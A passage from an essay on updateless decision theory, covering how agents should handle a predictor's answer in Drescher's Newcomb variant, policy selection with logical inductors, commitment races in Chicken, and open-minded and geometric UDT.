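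The agent also needs a way to learn that its choice of program affects the box. Demski has it face a long series of similar problems and occasionally adopt a program as an experiment, at moments that can't be predicted from the early prices. The predictor has run for longer, so it foresees even these experiments, and the agent finds the box full when it tries the one-boxing program.

An agent that experiments only with its final act can learn to choose the wrong act. In an example from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent gets a small reward for one act and a much larger reward if the predictor expects it to perform the other. The predictor knows no more than the agent does, so it can't foresee the experiments, and its prediction is the same whichever act the agent tries. The agent therefore learns to take the small reward and misses the large one.

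Policy selection works only if the early prices don't yet reflect the predictor's answer. If they already made either answer, "one box" or "two boxes", nearly certain whichever program the agent adopted, the program that takes both boxes would look $1,000 better, and the agent would face the original problem at an earlier stage.

So the procedure still depends on the agent not knowing the answer, but the agent doesn't have to refuse any deduction. It chooses its program after a run too short to have produced the answer, although it is hard to say in general how short that run should be.

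Sometimes this approach works only if the agent lacks a very basic fact. In another of Demski's examples, a creator wants an agent that plants flowers but gives it an unrelated goal. The creator reads the agent's code and switches the agent on only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never having existed. Once it knows that it exists, it has nothing to gain by planting. The early prices would therefore have to leave open whether the agent exists. Demski points out that an agent that starts with axioms about itself, or with sensory data, may infer that it exists before it has chosen a policy.

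### Having the answer without using it

Nesov reads Demski's procedure as allowing the agent to have the predictor's answer already, as long as it doesn't use the answer to choose its rule. Once the agent has chosen a rule, it can apply that rule to the answer immediately. This turns Drescher's problem into Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see what the predictor did and follows a rule it chose without relying on what it saw.

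A powerful agent makes this one decision as a weaker agent would, because the predictor can follow the simpler reasoning. The agent can use its full power for everything else. Nesov describes this as working in stages. The agent delays using some facts so that other parties can see how its choice depends on theirs.

A person would find it hard to reason as though she didn't know something she knows, but a program can make the choice in a separate calculation that doesn't receive the answer as an input. An agent with an inductor can recover the early prices by rerunning the inductor from the beginning and stopping early. This agent loses less by going back than the abstaining agent did, because it uses the early prices only to choose the rule, and the rule itself can use the later ones.

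In the comments on Demski's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that the best strategy might be to commit to ignoring the troublesome fact. Demski accepted this for special cases, but he didn't think all facts divide neatly into those to ignore and those to use. He thought the more general question was how the agent wants its action to depend on the information. With the unmarked buttons, for example, an agent told to ignore the simulation couldn't find the right button. The rule "press the button that takes one box" uses only the part of the result that the agent needs.

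Yudkowsky and Soares get a similar result without a separate first stage. In their theory, the agent's decision procedure takes the agent's observations as an input. An agent that sees a full box asks what would follow if its procedure returned "both boxes" for the input "full". A good predictor would have foreseen that output and left the box empty, so the agent takes one box. To reason this way, the agent needs a model in which the prediction depends on what its procedure returns. With Drescher's predictor, the model has to keep that dependence even after the agent has computed the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody yet has a general method for constructing such models, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

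### Yudkowsky and Soto on staying ignorant

In an essay on the limits of updateless agents, Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logic, sometimes described them as scared to learn more. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that he didn't recognise updateless choice in this description. He thought a rational agent should never have to refuse information, unless some perverse agent was specifically punishing it for having learned. On his view, new information doesn't harm an updateless agent because the agent responds to it as its earlier self would have wanted.

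Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn freely, and said he had exaggerated for a lay audience. For him the issue is whether an agent's action should depend on a piece of information. This dependence helps the agent respond well in some situations but lets others exploit the agent in different ones. The agent has to decide in advance whether to allow it, using its starting beliefs, and agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently. Soto doubts that any single rule is right for all starting beliefs.

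I see nothing left to dispute about the boxes, since both positions allow the agent to compute the answer and then take one box. One can accept Yudkowsky's claim that information does no harm to an agent that already has the right policy and still share Soto's concern about how an agent could know which policy is right.

Yudkowsky's exception is meant for perverse agents like Holton's god, who punishes long division, but it can also cover a predictor that is merely weak. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the agents that abstain from computing and take one box, but only 90% of those that compute the answer and then take one box, because long computations are harder to follow. Computing then costs the agent $90,000 on average, even though the agent never reacts to the answer and nobody is trying to punish it.

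The agent can reduce this loss by choosing its rule early and in a form the predictor can check, as it does in policy selection. If the predictor can't verify that the agent will keep to the rule after computing the answer, the agent still has a reason not to compute it, even if it would in fact keep to the rule.

### Taking one box when the other $1,000 is in view

An agent that follows this plan will take one box while knowing that the million is there, and so give up $1,000 that it could have taken. Many philosophers think this is irrational. Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, uses this point to argue against one-boxing in general. Suppose the predictor is reliable but fallible, and you know that you have the character of a one-boxer. Then you know that the predictor has foreseen this and that both boxes contain money, so you should take both. You may still expect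 to take only one, but people often expect to act irrationally. A two-boxer who knows her own character expects the opaque box to be empty, and still does best to take both. Pruss concludes that one-boxing principles are unstable, because discovering that you are firmly committed to them makes it irrational to follow them.

With an opaque box, this argument doesn't work against an evidential agent whose confidence depends on a choice it is still making. But once the agent has computed the answer, its confidence no longer depends on its choice, so the argument works. Pruss finds it obvious that one should take both boxes when they are transparent, though he notes that some people disagree.

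A defender of the plan can reply that, if the predictor is accurate, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million won't see it. The million is there because the agent leaves the $1,000 behind. Pruss can accept this and still point out that the agent now knows the box is full and would get more money by taking both. Gauthier and his critics have the same dispute over the toxin puzzle, and making the boxes transparent doesn't settle it.

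Taking only the opaque box is harder to defend when the agent finds it empty, because the agent then leaves with nothing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, this happens to one in a hundred agents that always take one box. Whether the agent needs to accept this depends on what the predictor asks. If it asks only what the agent would do on finding the box full, the agent can safely take both boxes on finding it empty, which raises its average payoff from $990,000 to $990,010. If the predictor may also ask what the agent would do on finding the box empty, an agent that would then take both risks losing the million.

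The reply also relies on the claim that agents with this response end up richer, but Pruss doubts that this shows much. One could regret having any correct principle if a madman were torturing everyone who had it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a case closer to the box problem, called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she works out that you would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and nothing if you would take only one. The two-boxer can leave with $1,001,000 and the one-boxer with at most $1,000.

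Being a one-boxer therefore makes an agent richer overall only if ordinary Newcomb problems are at least slightly more likely than Schwarz's. An agent that chooses policies can accept this, since it ranks policies by how they do against the predictors it expects to meet, and in Drescher's problem it knows which kind it has met. But it can't argue that one-boxing makes agents richer whichever predictor they meet.

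*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* suggests a different reply. If the predictor works by simulating the agent in front of a full box, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulated copy. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the real box to be full. Suppose the agent cares only about the real payoff and assigns probability *s* to being the copy. Taking one box then gains $1,000,000 × *s* and loses $1,000 × (1 − *s*), so even a causal agent should take one box if *s* is above about one in a thousand. This reply doesn't work for Drescher's predictor, which doesn't simulate the agent, so the agent can't be a copy.

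The same essay describes an agent that pays a $1,001 deposit before it sees the boxes and gets it back only if it takes one box. If the box is full, the agent gains $1,000,000 by taking one box and $999,999 by taking both. If the box is empty, it gains nothing by taking one and loses $1 by taking both. The agent does better to take one box whatever it sees, so taking one box is rational.

If a perfect predictor foresees all this, an agent that pays the deposit and takes one box gets $1,000,000, while an agent that pays no deposit and takes both gets $1,000. The deposit is therefore worth $999,000, as much as abstaining was. The essay leaves open whether the standard account of planning lets an evidential agent reason this way. A causal agent wouldn't pay the deposit if the predictor had already acted, because the deposit would lead it to give up the visible $1,000 without changing what was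 in the box. Kavka ruled out such arrangements in the toxin puzzle, but Drescher's problem allows them. The objection to one-boxing in front of a full box therefore matters most for an agent that has only its earlier decision to hold it to the plan.

### What the early agent has to rely on

Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) describes a different difficulty. In the simple models where updateless choice is well defined, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observation. Because it never becomes more capable, it can choose a response to every possible observation at the start, and its later selves can follow those choices without thinking. An agent that also learns logic becomes more capable over time, so at the start it can't work out a response to everything it might later deduce. It has to choose a complicated program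 for its later self to run, which means deferring to a stronger agent that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to a human trying to direct a more powerful AI.

This difficulty hardly arises with the ordinary boxes, because the possible answers are "one box" and "two boxes", and even a very weak agent can write down what to do for each. It does arise when the response depends on something that only the stronger agent can work out. The early agent with the unmarked buttons can write "press the button that takes one box", but it has to rely on its later self to read the instruction as intended. By then the later self knows that the box is full, and it would gain $1,000 by reading the instruction differently.

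In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an earlier agent has no wish to modify a later one. They first consider an agent that chooses its entire policy at once from its initial beliefs. They prove that if its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself, because some other policy produces the same behaviour, and so the same payoff, without self-modification. They don't find this result very satisfying, because no real agent can choose all its responses in one calculation. A real agent does new thinking when it faces a situation, so its earlier self has to trust it without knowing in advance what it will do.

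Demski and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that chooses one response at a time. Such an agent can get stuck. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red. They prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself if it never faces such traps, but they admit that the result depends too heavily on this assumption. They present their results as preliminary sketches.

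Drescher's problem also challenges the assumption that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, because a weak predictor can foresee one-boxing only if the agent decides on it quickly enough. Any proof that an early agent can trust a later one would have to account for how long the later one thinks.

The early agent may also have poor grounds for its choice. In his follow-up post, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski notes that the theory of logical inductors guarantees almost nothing about the quality of their early prices. An agent can protect itself by adopting a policy of thinking longer before it chooses, but it will do this only if its early prices correctly reflect how unreliable they are.

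Policy selection is also vulnerable to self-fulfilling proofs. Demski describes a troll that blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as one of its experiments, so crossing on purpose is safe. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the claim is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent finds the proof and stops crossing. Shortening the first stage only delays this, because the stage has to get longer over the series of problems for the agent to keep learning. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted in the comments that it worked.

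### Whether not using a fact leads to the same regress

The abstaining agent had difficulty because its reason for not deducing the answer already suggested what the answer was. Soto's essay describes a similar difficulty for an agent that has the answer and wants not to use it. If the agent learned everything first and then decided which facts to use, its procedure for deciding would depend on everything it had learned. To keep the predictor's answer out of that decision, the agent would need an earlier decision about which facts the procedure may consider, and the same problem would arise for that earlier decision.

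The regress stops if the agent makes one of these decisions without the answer. In policy selection, the agent chooses a program before the answer is available. On Nesov's reading, it can make the decision later, in a calculation that doesn't receive the answer. Either way, the agent doesn't have to examine the answer to set it aside.

An agent that wants not to use the answer also doesn't have to block every derivation of it. It only has to keep the answer from affecting one act. A program that always takes one box, whatever its input, ensures this. The agent can derive the answer in many ways, write it down and use it for other purposes, and the program will still take one box.

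This protection weakens if the rule has exceptions. A sensible designer might prefer "take one box, unless this turns out not to be the problem I had in mind". The agent then has to judge whether the exception applies when it already knows the answer and would gain $1,000 by deciding that it does. It may therefore find a reason to apply the exception whenever the box is full. To prevent this, the early agent would have to specify which facts count towards an exception, and then which facts count towards deciding that. The regress returns wherever the rule relies on later judgement, and Garrabrant's early agent has to rely on it a great deal.

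Even a rule without exceptions works only if the agent doesn't compare its options again after computing the answer, because an evidential agent that did so would abandon the rule. A designer can leave the second comparison out of a program, but a person can't skip it so easily and may find it simpler not to start the calculation.

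## Deciding which facts to leave alone without examining them

An agent facing Drescher's predictor knows which fact to be careful with because the problem description specifies it. Outside such problems, an agent knows many facts and could deduce many more, without being told which ones it would do better not to act on. Whether it plans to abstain from a deduction or fix its response in advance, it must first identify the dangerous facts, before they can influence how it identifies them.

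### What an agent loses by not reacting

Soto's essay illustrates the stakes with a version of the game that depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. If the digit is odd, the agent is asked for $100. If it is even, the agent receives $1,000, but only if it would have paid had the digit been odd. Being willing to pay is worth $450 on average to an agent that doesn't know the digit, and an agent that reacted to the digit would lose this. The agent therefore has a reason not to let its response depend on the digit, but the digit might also be useful in situations unrelated to the game.

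If the agent knew what those situations were, it would have no conflict to resolve. Soto imagines an agent that will need the digit only if a television quiz host asks for it. This agent can plan to compute the digit when the host asks, give the answer and then forget it. Or, if the agent knows that this game is the only danger, it can commit to paying in the game and use the digit freely everywhere else. An agent that decides to take one box and then computes the predictor's answer does the same.

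The trade-off therefore arises for agents that don't know what they will face. Such an agent has to guess, for every fact it could learn, whether letting its acts depend on that fact will do more good than harm.

### Soto's argument against sorting the facts afterwards

It seems the agent could avoid guessing by learning everything and then deciding what to use. Soto's reply, which produced the regress at the end of the discussion of policies, amounts to the following argument.

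1. An agent that learns everything but uses only the safe facts needs a rule for sorting them.
2. Either the rule's verdicts depend on everything the agent has learned, or they don't.
3. If they do, the dangerous facts affect the agent's acts through the rule, and the strategic benefit of not reacting to them is lost.
4. If they don't, the agent is simply being updateless about whatever the rule leaves out.
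5. So no sorting rule gives an agent both the full benefit of learning and the full benefit of not reacting.

One could reject the first premise because, as Demski told Armstrong, facts don't divide neatly into safe and dangerous ones. An agent could instead have a policy for responding to each fact. But it has to choose that policy using some facts and not others, so the same question comes up about the policy.

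The second premise is true, but its second option covers a wide range of rules. One such rule sorts facts by subject without looking at their content. For example, an agent could set aside every statement about the output of a program that predicts it. This rule treats "the answer is one box" and "the answer is two boxes" alike, so following it doesn't reveal which is true. But the same information can reach the agent under another description. "The opaque box is full" doesn't mention a program, and recognising every such statement would require much of the reasoning the agent was trying to avoid.

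The third premise is too strong. A rule that takes the predictor's answer as an input but always ignores it does no harm. The harmful rule is to use a fact whenever doing so looks profitable given everything the agent knows. With the boxes, using the answer looks $1,000 better whatever the answer is, so an agent following this rule always uses it, and the predictor leaves the box empty. Unfortunately, this is also the kind of rule that gave the agent a reason to learn everything first.

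The fourth premise overstates what an agent loses by being updateless. An agent that keeps the predictor's answer out of one choice can still use it for everything else. But if the agent was wrong to think the fact dangerous, it can't use the fact to correct that judgement.

So the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Soto draws. The agent has to make at least one judgement about what to use, and it has to do so without the facts in question. That judgement can be no better than the beliefs behind it. This does almost no harm in the case of the boxes, because the agent knows the problem in detail, but it could do a lot of harm if the agent knew very little when it made the judgement.

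A commenter on Soto's essay was more hopeful, arguing that if an agent calculates that some information would harm it, it has found a situation in which it would misuse that information. The agent can then correct its policy for that situation, and at worst it can do what it would have done without the information. Soto agreed that an updateless agent handles information in the way that is best according to its starting beliefs, but pointed out that those beliefs may be wrong about what is best.

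### Chicken and early commitment

Soto's main example of a bad early judgement comes from the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare to keep going. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **First driver dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

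A cautious driver might plan to see what the other driver does and dare only if she swerves. But if she learns of this plan, she can control his move by choosing hers, so she will dare, and he will swerve and get −1. If he had committed to daring whatever she did, she might have swerved.

A driver can learn what the other driver will do by watching her, but Soto points out that he can also learn it by thinking about her incentives. After a few seconds' thought, he may worry that more thinking will convince him she is going to dare, leaving him no good option except to swerve. So he decides to commit himself while he is still unsure what she will do.

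Let *r* be his probability that she will notice the commitment and swerve. Committing is then worth −10 × (1 − *r*). If he expects that further thinking would end with him swerving and getting −1, he will commit whenever *r* is above 0.9. Suppose both drivers reason this way and each is 95% sure the other will swerve. Each expects −0.5 from committing, so both commit. They crash and get −10 each, the worst outcome in the table.

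Both drivers chose what looked best given their beliefs at the time. If either had thought a little longer, he might have realised that the other was probably reasoning in the same way, so 95% was far too high. But each stopped thinking to avoid learning about the other. Soto doesn't know how common such beliefs are, and he sees some reason to expect that most strategic thinking is safe. He worries that an agent may notice the advantage of committing first while its other opinions are still arbitrary.

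The agent with the boxes also did well by choosing early, but its predictor follows a fixed rule instead of trying to commit first, and loses nothing when the agent takes one box. In Chicken, each side gains by committing before the other, so advice to act before learning too much can ruin both if both follow it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* recognises only two deadlines for committing and argues that neither is urgent. An agent has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment by simulating it, and before its own deliberation becomes too long for the other side to simulate. These match the two conditions in the timeline for the boxes. The argument seems right if full simulation is the only threat, but Soto's drivers learn about each other from much cruder reasoning. The essay adds that agents simple enough to commit like rocks have little power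 in practice, some of them because they are unintelligent. But two drivers who commit hastily can still crash into each other, even if neither has power over wiser agents.

Another suggestion, from the comments on Soto's essay, is that a driver should sometimes dare even when the other has committed herself to daring, often enough to make her regret it. If he dares with probability *x*, she gets −10*x* on average. Agreeing to toss a coin for who swerves would have given her −0.5, so bullying is worse for her if *x* is above 0.05. At *x* = 0.05 he gets −1.45 on average, a modest loss compared with the −1 he gets by always swerving. Soto replied that the other driver might have a different idea of a fair outcome and punish him for insisting on his. The driver also has to adopt the policy of sometimes daring before he knows what she has done, since afterwards swerving is better for him.

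A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026), an introduction to bargains between parties that can't communicate, suggests separating the task of establishing coordination with the other party from that of pursuing one's own goals. The hasty driver combines the two. The agents would first agree to let a shared computation, something like a contract, influence what they do. They would choose the contract based on their values but without knowing its specific consequences, and only then would the computation use information about who had signed. The two drivers could sign a contract that tossed the coin for them. Each would get −0.5 on average, and neither would gain by disobeying the result. But each driver would first have to judge that it was safe to let the contract influence him, and a driver who had already committed himself to daring would never reach that step.

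### When the first stage should end

Policy selection, in which an agent uses early market prices to choose how it will use later ones, needs a similar judgement about timing. The first stage has to last long enough for the prices to become sensible but end before they reflect the fact to which the agent shouldn't react. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski calls the length of this stage f(*n*), where *n* is the length of the whole run, and suggests log *n* as an example. With logarithms to base 2, the agent would choose its policy after about 20 steps in a run of a million.

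Demski offers no principled way to choose f. His results describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, so they don't establish whether 20 steps are enough for a particular problem. In the game with the digit, the agent pays as long as the market at stage f(*n*) is too weak to compute the digit. A designer who wants the agent to pay on easier digits too can shorten the first stage, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that treats an easy digit as undecided has to take crazier possibilities seriously. For example, it would pay on a bet about whether 17 × 23 is odd only if it chose its policy when it could barely multiply.

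There may also be no good time to stop. Suppose the early prices take 300 steps to reflect that the agent's choice of program affects what is in the box, but a short argument brings the predictor's answer into the prices after 200. An agent that runs long enough to understand the problem will then already have the answer. The agent also has to use the same stopping point for every fact, although some facts it needs will be harder to derive than some that harm it.

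Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the very beginning and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise them. In *Predictable Exploration*, he suggests that an agent might gain a lot by choosing policies about only a few key beliefs, but he finds it unclear which beliefs it would be sensible to choose. He would be surprised if there were a principled way to find the right stopping point, though he would also be surprised if nobody could say anything formal about it.

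### Adding another level

In a comment on Demski's essay, Richard Ngo proposed adding a stage before the first. The agent would run the inductor to stage f(f(*n*)) and use those prices to decide how to choose its policy from the prices at stage f(*n*). With the logarithms above, an agent with about four steps of experience would decide how an agent with 20 steps should choose a policy for an agent with a million.

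Demski thought it would be better to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about, because updating too little carries different risks from updating too much. The first may lead an agent to give control to beings that we don't think exist, and the second may make it miss chances to cooperate with agents elsewhere that reason as it does.

Soto replied that he and Demski had tried some extra levels, which can help in particular cases but don't remove the trade-off. Each level gives more protection against dangerous facts but also means that an agent that knows less makes the first decision. He argued that the two things Demski wants to avoid are opposite ends of one scale, since prices are chaotic when the market has learned too little and contain dangerous knowledge when it has learned too much. Finding the right point between them requires either lucky starting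 beliefs or already knowing which facts to use, which means having thought about those facts. Soto therefore thinks that researchers should study the beliefs and situations that agents actually have instead of looking for a general solution.

An extra level doesn't help with the boxes, because judging when to stop is no easier there than judging what to do. To choose between stopping at step 20 and stopping at step 200, the earliest agent would have to know when the prices will reflect the predictor's answer, and it can't work that out in four steps of reasoning.

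The economist Barton Lipman modelled a related regress in 1991. An agent with limited powers of reasoning has to decide what to do, how to decide, how to decide how to decide, and so on. Lipman showed that such a regress can have a fixed point, at which a further level of deciding would change nothing, so an agent facing the regress can still have a well-defined choice.

A proof that the regress can settle doesn't answer Soto, whose complaint concerns what the agent knows when it makes the decision that settles the others. An evidential agent that has computed the predictor's answer prefers to take both boxes. If it asks whether it should use the answer in this way, it will say yes, because using the answer gains $1,000, and it will approve of that reasoning for the same reason at every higher level. An agent that chooses from its early beliefs prefers the rule of always taking one box, and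 will still prefer to keep it when it judges by those beliefs at every higher level. Both are fixed points, but the first is worth $1,000 and the second $1,000,000, and the proof doesn't show that the regress will settle on the second.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

A commenter on Soto's essay proposed a simple stopping rule, under which an agent updates on everything it computes and nothing it observes. The rule never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so a driver in Chicken could think about the other driver for as long as he liked. The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose money on bets about a digit of pi, but didn't expect such bets to be common.

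One of Soto's two objections was that no sharp line separates what an agent works out from what it observes. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The commenter replied that the line is clear enough for a given agent, which receives observations through a channel and does its calculations internally. But the same fact can fall on either side of that line, depending on how the agent learns it. If the agent runs the predictor's program itself, it updates on the answer, as the rule requires, and takes both boxes. If it pays someone else to run the program and reads the result, the answer is an observation, and the agent takes one box.

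Soto also objected that the rule is safe only if everyone follows it. Some agents may see an advantage in refusing to update on a calculation, particularly if they made up their minds early. An agent that updates on every calculation would then have to give way to them.

The rule doesn't help with Drescher's problem, because it amounts to the original form of updateless decision theory, which fails against this predictor. The commenter suggested that such an agent could protect itself with an outside commitment, like paying a deposit that it forfeits if it takes both boxes. Soto answered that the agent would have to commit before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be a bad one.

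### Open-minded updatelessness

Other proposals let an agent revise some of its starting beliefs without updating on everything it learns. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), distinguish being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. For example, someone playing a board game may discover halfway through that it has an important rule they were unaware of. A closed-minded updateless agent would carry on with its original plan, while an open-minded one works out what probabilities it should have started with if it had known of the new possibility, and switches to the policy that is best given those probabilities.

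In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first. A normal predictor foresees her policy perfectly and makes its best reply, so if she would dare even after seeing it dare, it swerves and she gets 0. Alice therefore plans to dare whatever she sees. Then she sees the predictor dare, and realizes for the first time that it might be crazy, meaning that it dares whatever her policy is. She gets −10 if they crash and −1 if she swerves, so by her revised beliefs she should swerve if the prior probability of a crazy predictor, before she saw it dare, was above 10%. Suppose she puts that prior at 50%.

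| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare whatever she discovers** | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| **Swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Being open-minded gains Alice 4 on average, but it also lets a normal predictor exploit her. If the predictor foresees that seeing it dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, it will dare. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that looks best on its revised beliefs and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the policy, because putting safety from exploitation first would have Alice keep daring even when she thought a crash quite likely.

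This distinction fits the box problem well. An agent facing Drescher's problem is aware of both answers from the start, so computing "one box" settles an uncertainty without revealing a new possibility. An open-minded agent would therefore keep to its policy of taking one box. If it realised for the first time that it might be facing Schwarz's demon, who rewards two-boxers, it could revise that policy. This gives the agent a principled way to include the exception "unless this turns out not to be the problem I had in mind".

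However, Macé and colleagues don't work out how the proposal applies to logical facts, and they assume some theory of what an agent's starting beliefs should be. An agent that wanted the extra $1,000 could try to treat the computed answer as a new possibility. They also point out that a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate. With a predictor as weak as Drescher's, this would be a reason to give up being open-minded about the boxes.

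### How long to keep faith with old beliefs

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes the problem that these proposals address. An agent with fixed starting beliefs does well in a clearly defined problem to which those beliefs give a high probability, but in some senses it doesn't learn. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives an example in which a predictor tosses a coin once. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100 every week. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 for each week that it predicts the agent would have paid after tails. An updateless agent that has seen tails keeps paying every week because of what it would have received after heads, even though it knows the coin landed tails.

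Demski also imagines an agent that initially gave a 50% probability to living among lizards who greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update. The agent finds itself on Earth, but it still acts to please the lizards because its starting beliefs gave them so much weight. An agent needs broad starting beliefs to learn which world it is in, and broad beliefs will include many worlds like the lizards' world. Wei Dai objected that ordinary agents also have this trouble, since one might never eat apples because it believed a god would reward it after death for abstaining. Demski replied that evidence can lower an ordinary agent's probability for the god, whereas only the original probability matters to an updateless agent.

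He considers a requirement he calls eventual learning, under which the agent always follows the policy that looks best according to its beliefs at some earlier moment, and that earlier moment moves forward without limit. Such an agent would pay for a while and then stop. With the boxes, it will eventually update on the predictor's answer too, so it gets the million only if it chooses before then. How fast the earlier moment should advance is the same unanswered question as how long the first stage of policy selection should be.

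An imaginary critic in the essay pointed out that an updating agent would have a reason to turn itself into an updateless one. Demski answered that he knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would leave itself unmodified. The results that he and colleagues sketched about seven months later only partly fill this gap, because the strongest applies to an agent that can choose its whole policy at once.

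Demski also suggests treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose the predictor will make only five visits and the agent has $500. The agent multiplies its final wealth in one world by its final wealth in the other, instead of averaging the two amounts.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
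| **1** | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| **2** | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| **3** | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| **4** | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| **5** | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

An agent that maximised its average gain across the two worlds would pay all five times, but one that maximises the product of the gains pays twice, so it doesn't sacrifice everything in one world for the other. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) develops this into a specific proposal, in which a designer divides the agent's starting beliefs into hypotheses. The fallback for each hypothesis is what the agent would get by simply updating, and the agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over their fallbacks.

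Under this proposal, the agent's behaviour depends on how the designer divides its beliefs into hypotheses. Suppose the predictor makes a single visit. If every hypothesis leaves the coin open, a policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under each, and the agent pays. If one hypothesis is that the coin lands heads and another that it lands tails, the policy can only lose $100 under the second, so there is no bargain and the agent refuses. The designer still has to decide which facts the agent should be updateless about, but now does so by choosing which facts to leave open within a hypothesis.

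In response to Demski's 2024 essay, Soto objected that an agent can't tell safe updates from unsafe ones in advance, since someone might punish it even for revising its starting beliefs. Demski was willing to assume that no one does this, as long as the resulting theory behaved fairly sensibly if someone did. He added that an agent could accept such offers some of the time and get part of both benefits. Soto answered that this only divides the problem into several decisions, and that in each one the agent still has to give up one benefit for the other.

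Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher who also suggested the idea of bargaining, separates the observations an agent can plan for from those it can't. An agent can apply this distinction without examining the dangerous fact, because it doesn't need to know which answer is true to tell whether it has a plan for each one. The two answers in Drescher's problem are easy to plan for, so the agent can decide in advance how to respond to each and keep to that plan. An observation it couldn't plan for would require new thinking when it arrived, and another party could exploit that by surprising the agent, as the normal predictor surprises Alice. According to Soto, Diffractor has unpublished results suggesting that good updateless policies aren't very hard to compute, but the results rely on the assumption that the agent's surroundings contain few facts it would be harmed by learning. Drescher's boxes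 contain only one such fact, but in Chicken almost anything a driver works out about the other driver could be harmful to learn.
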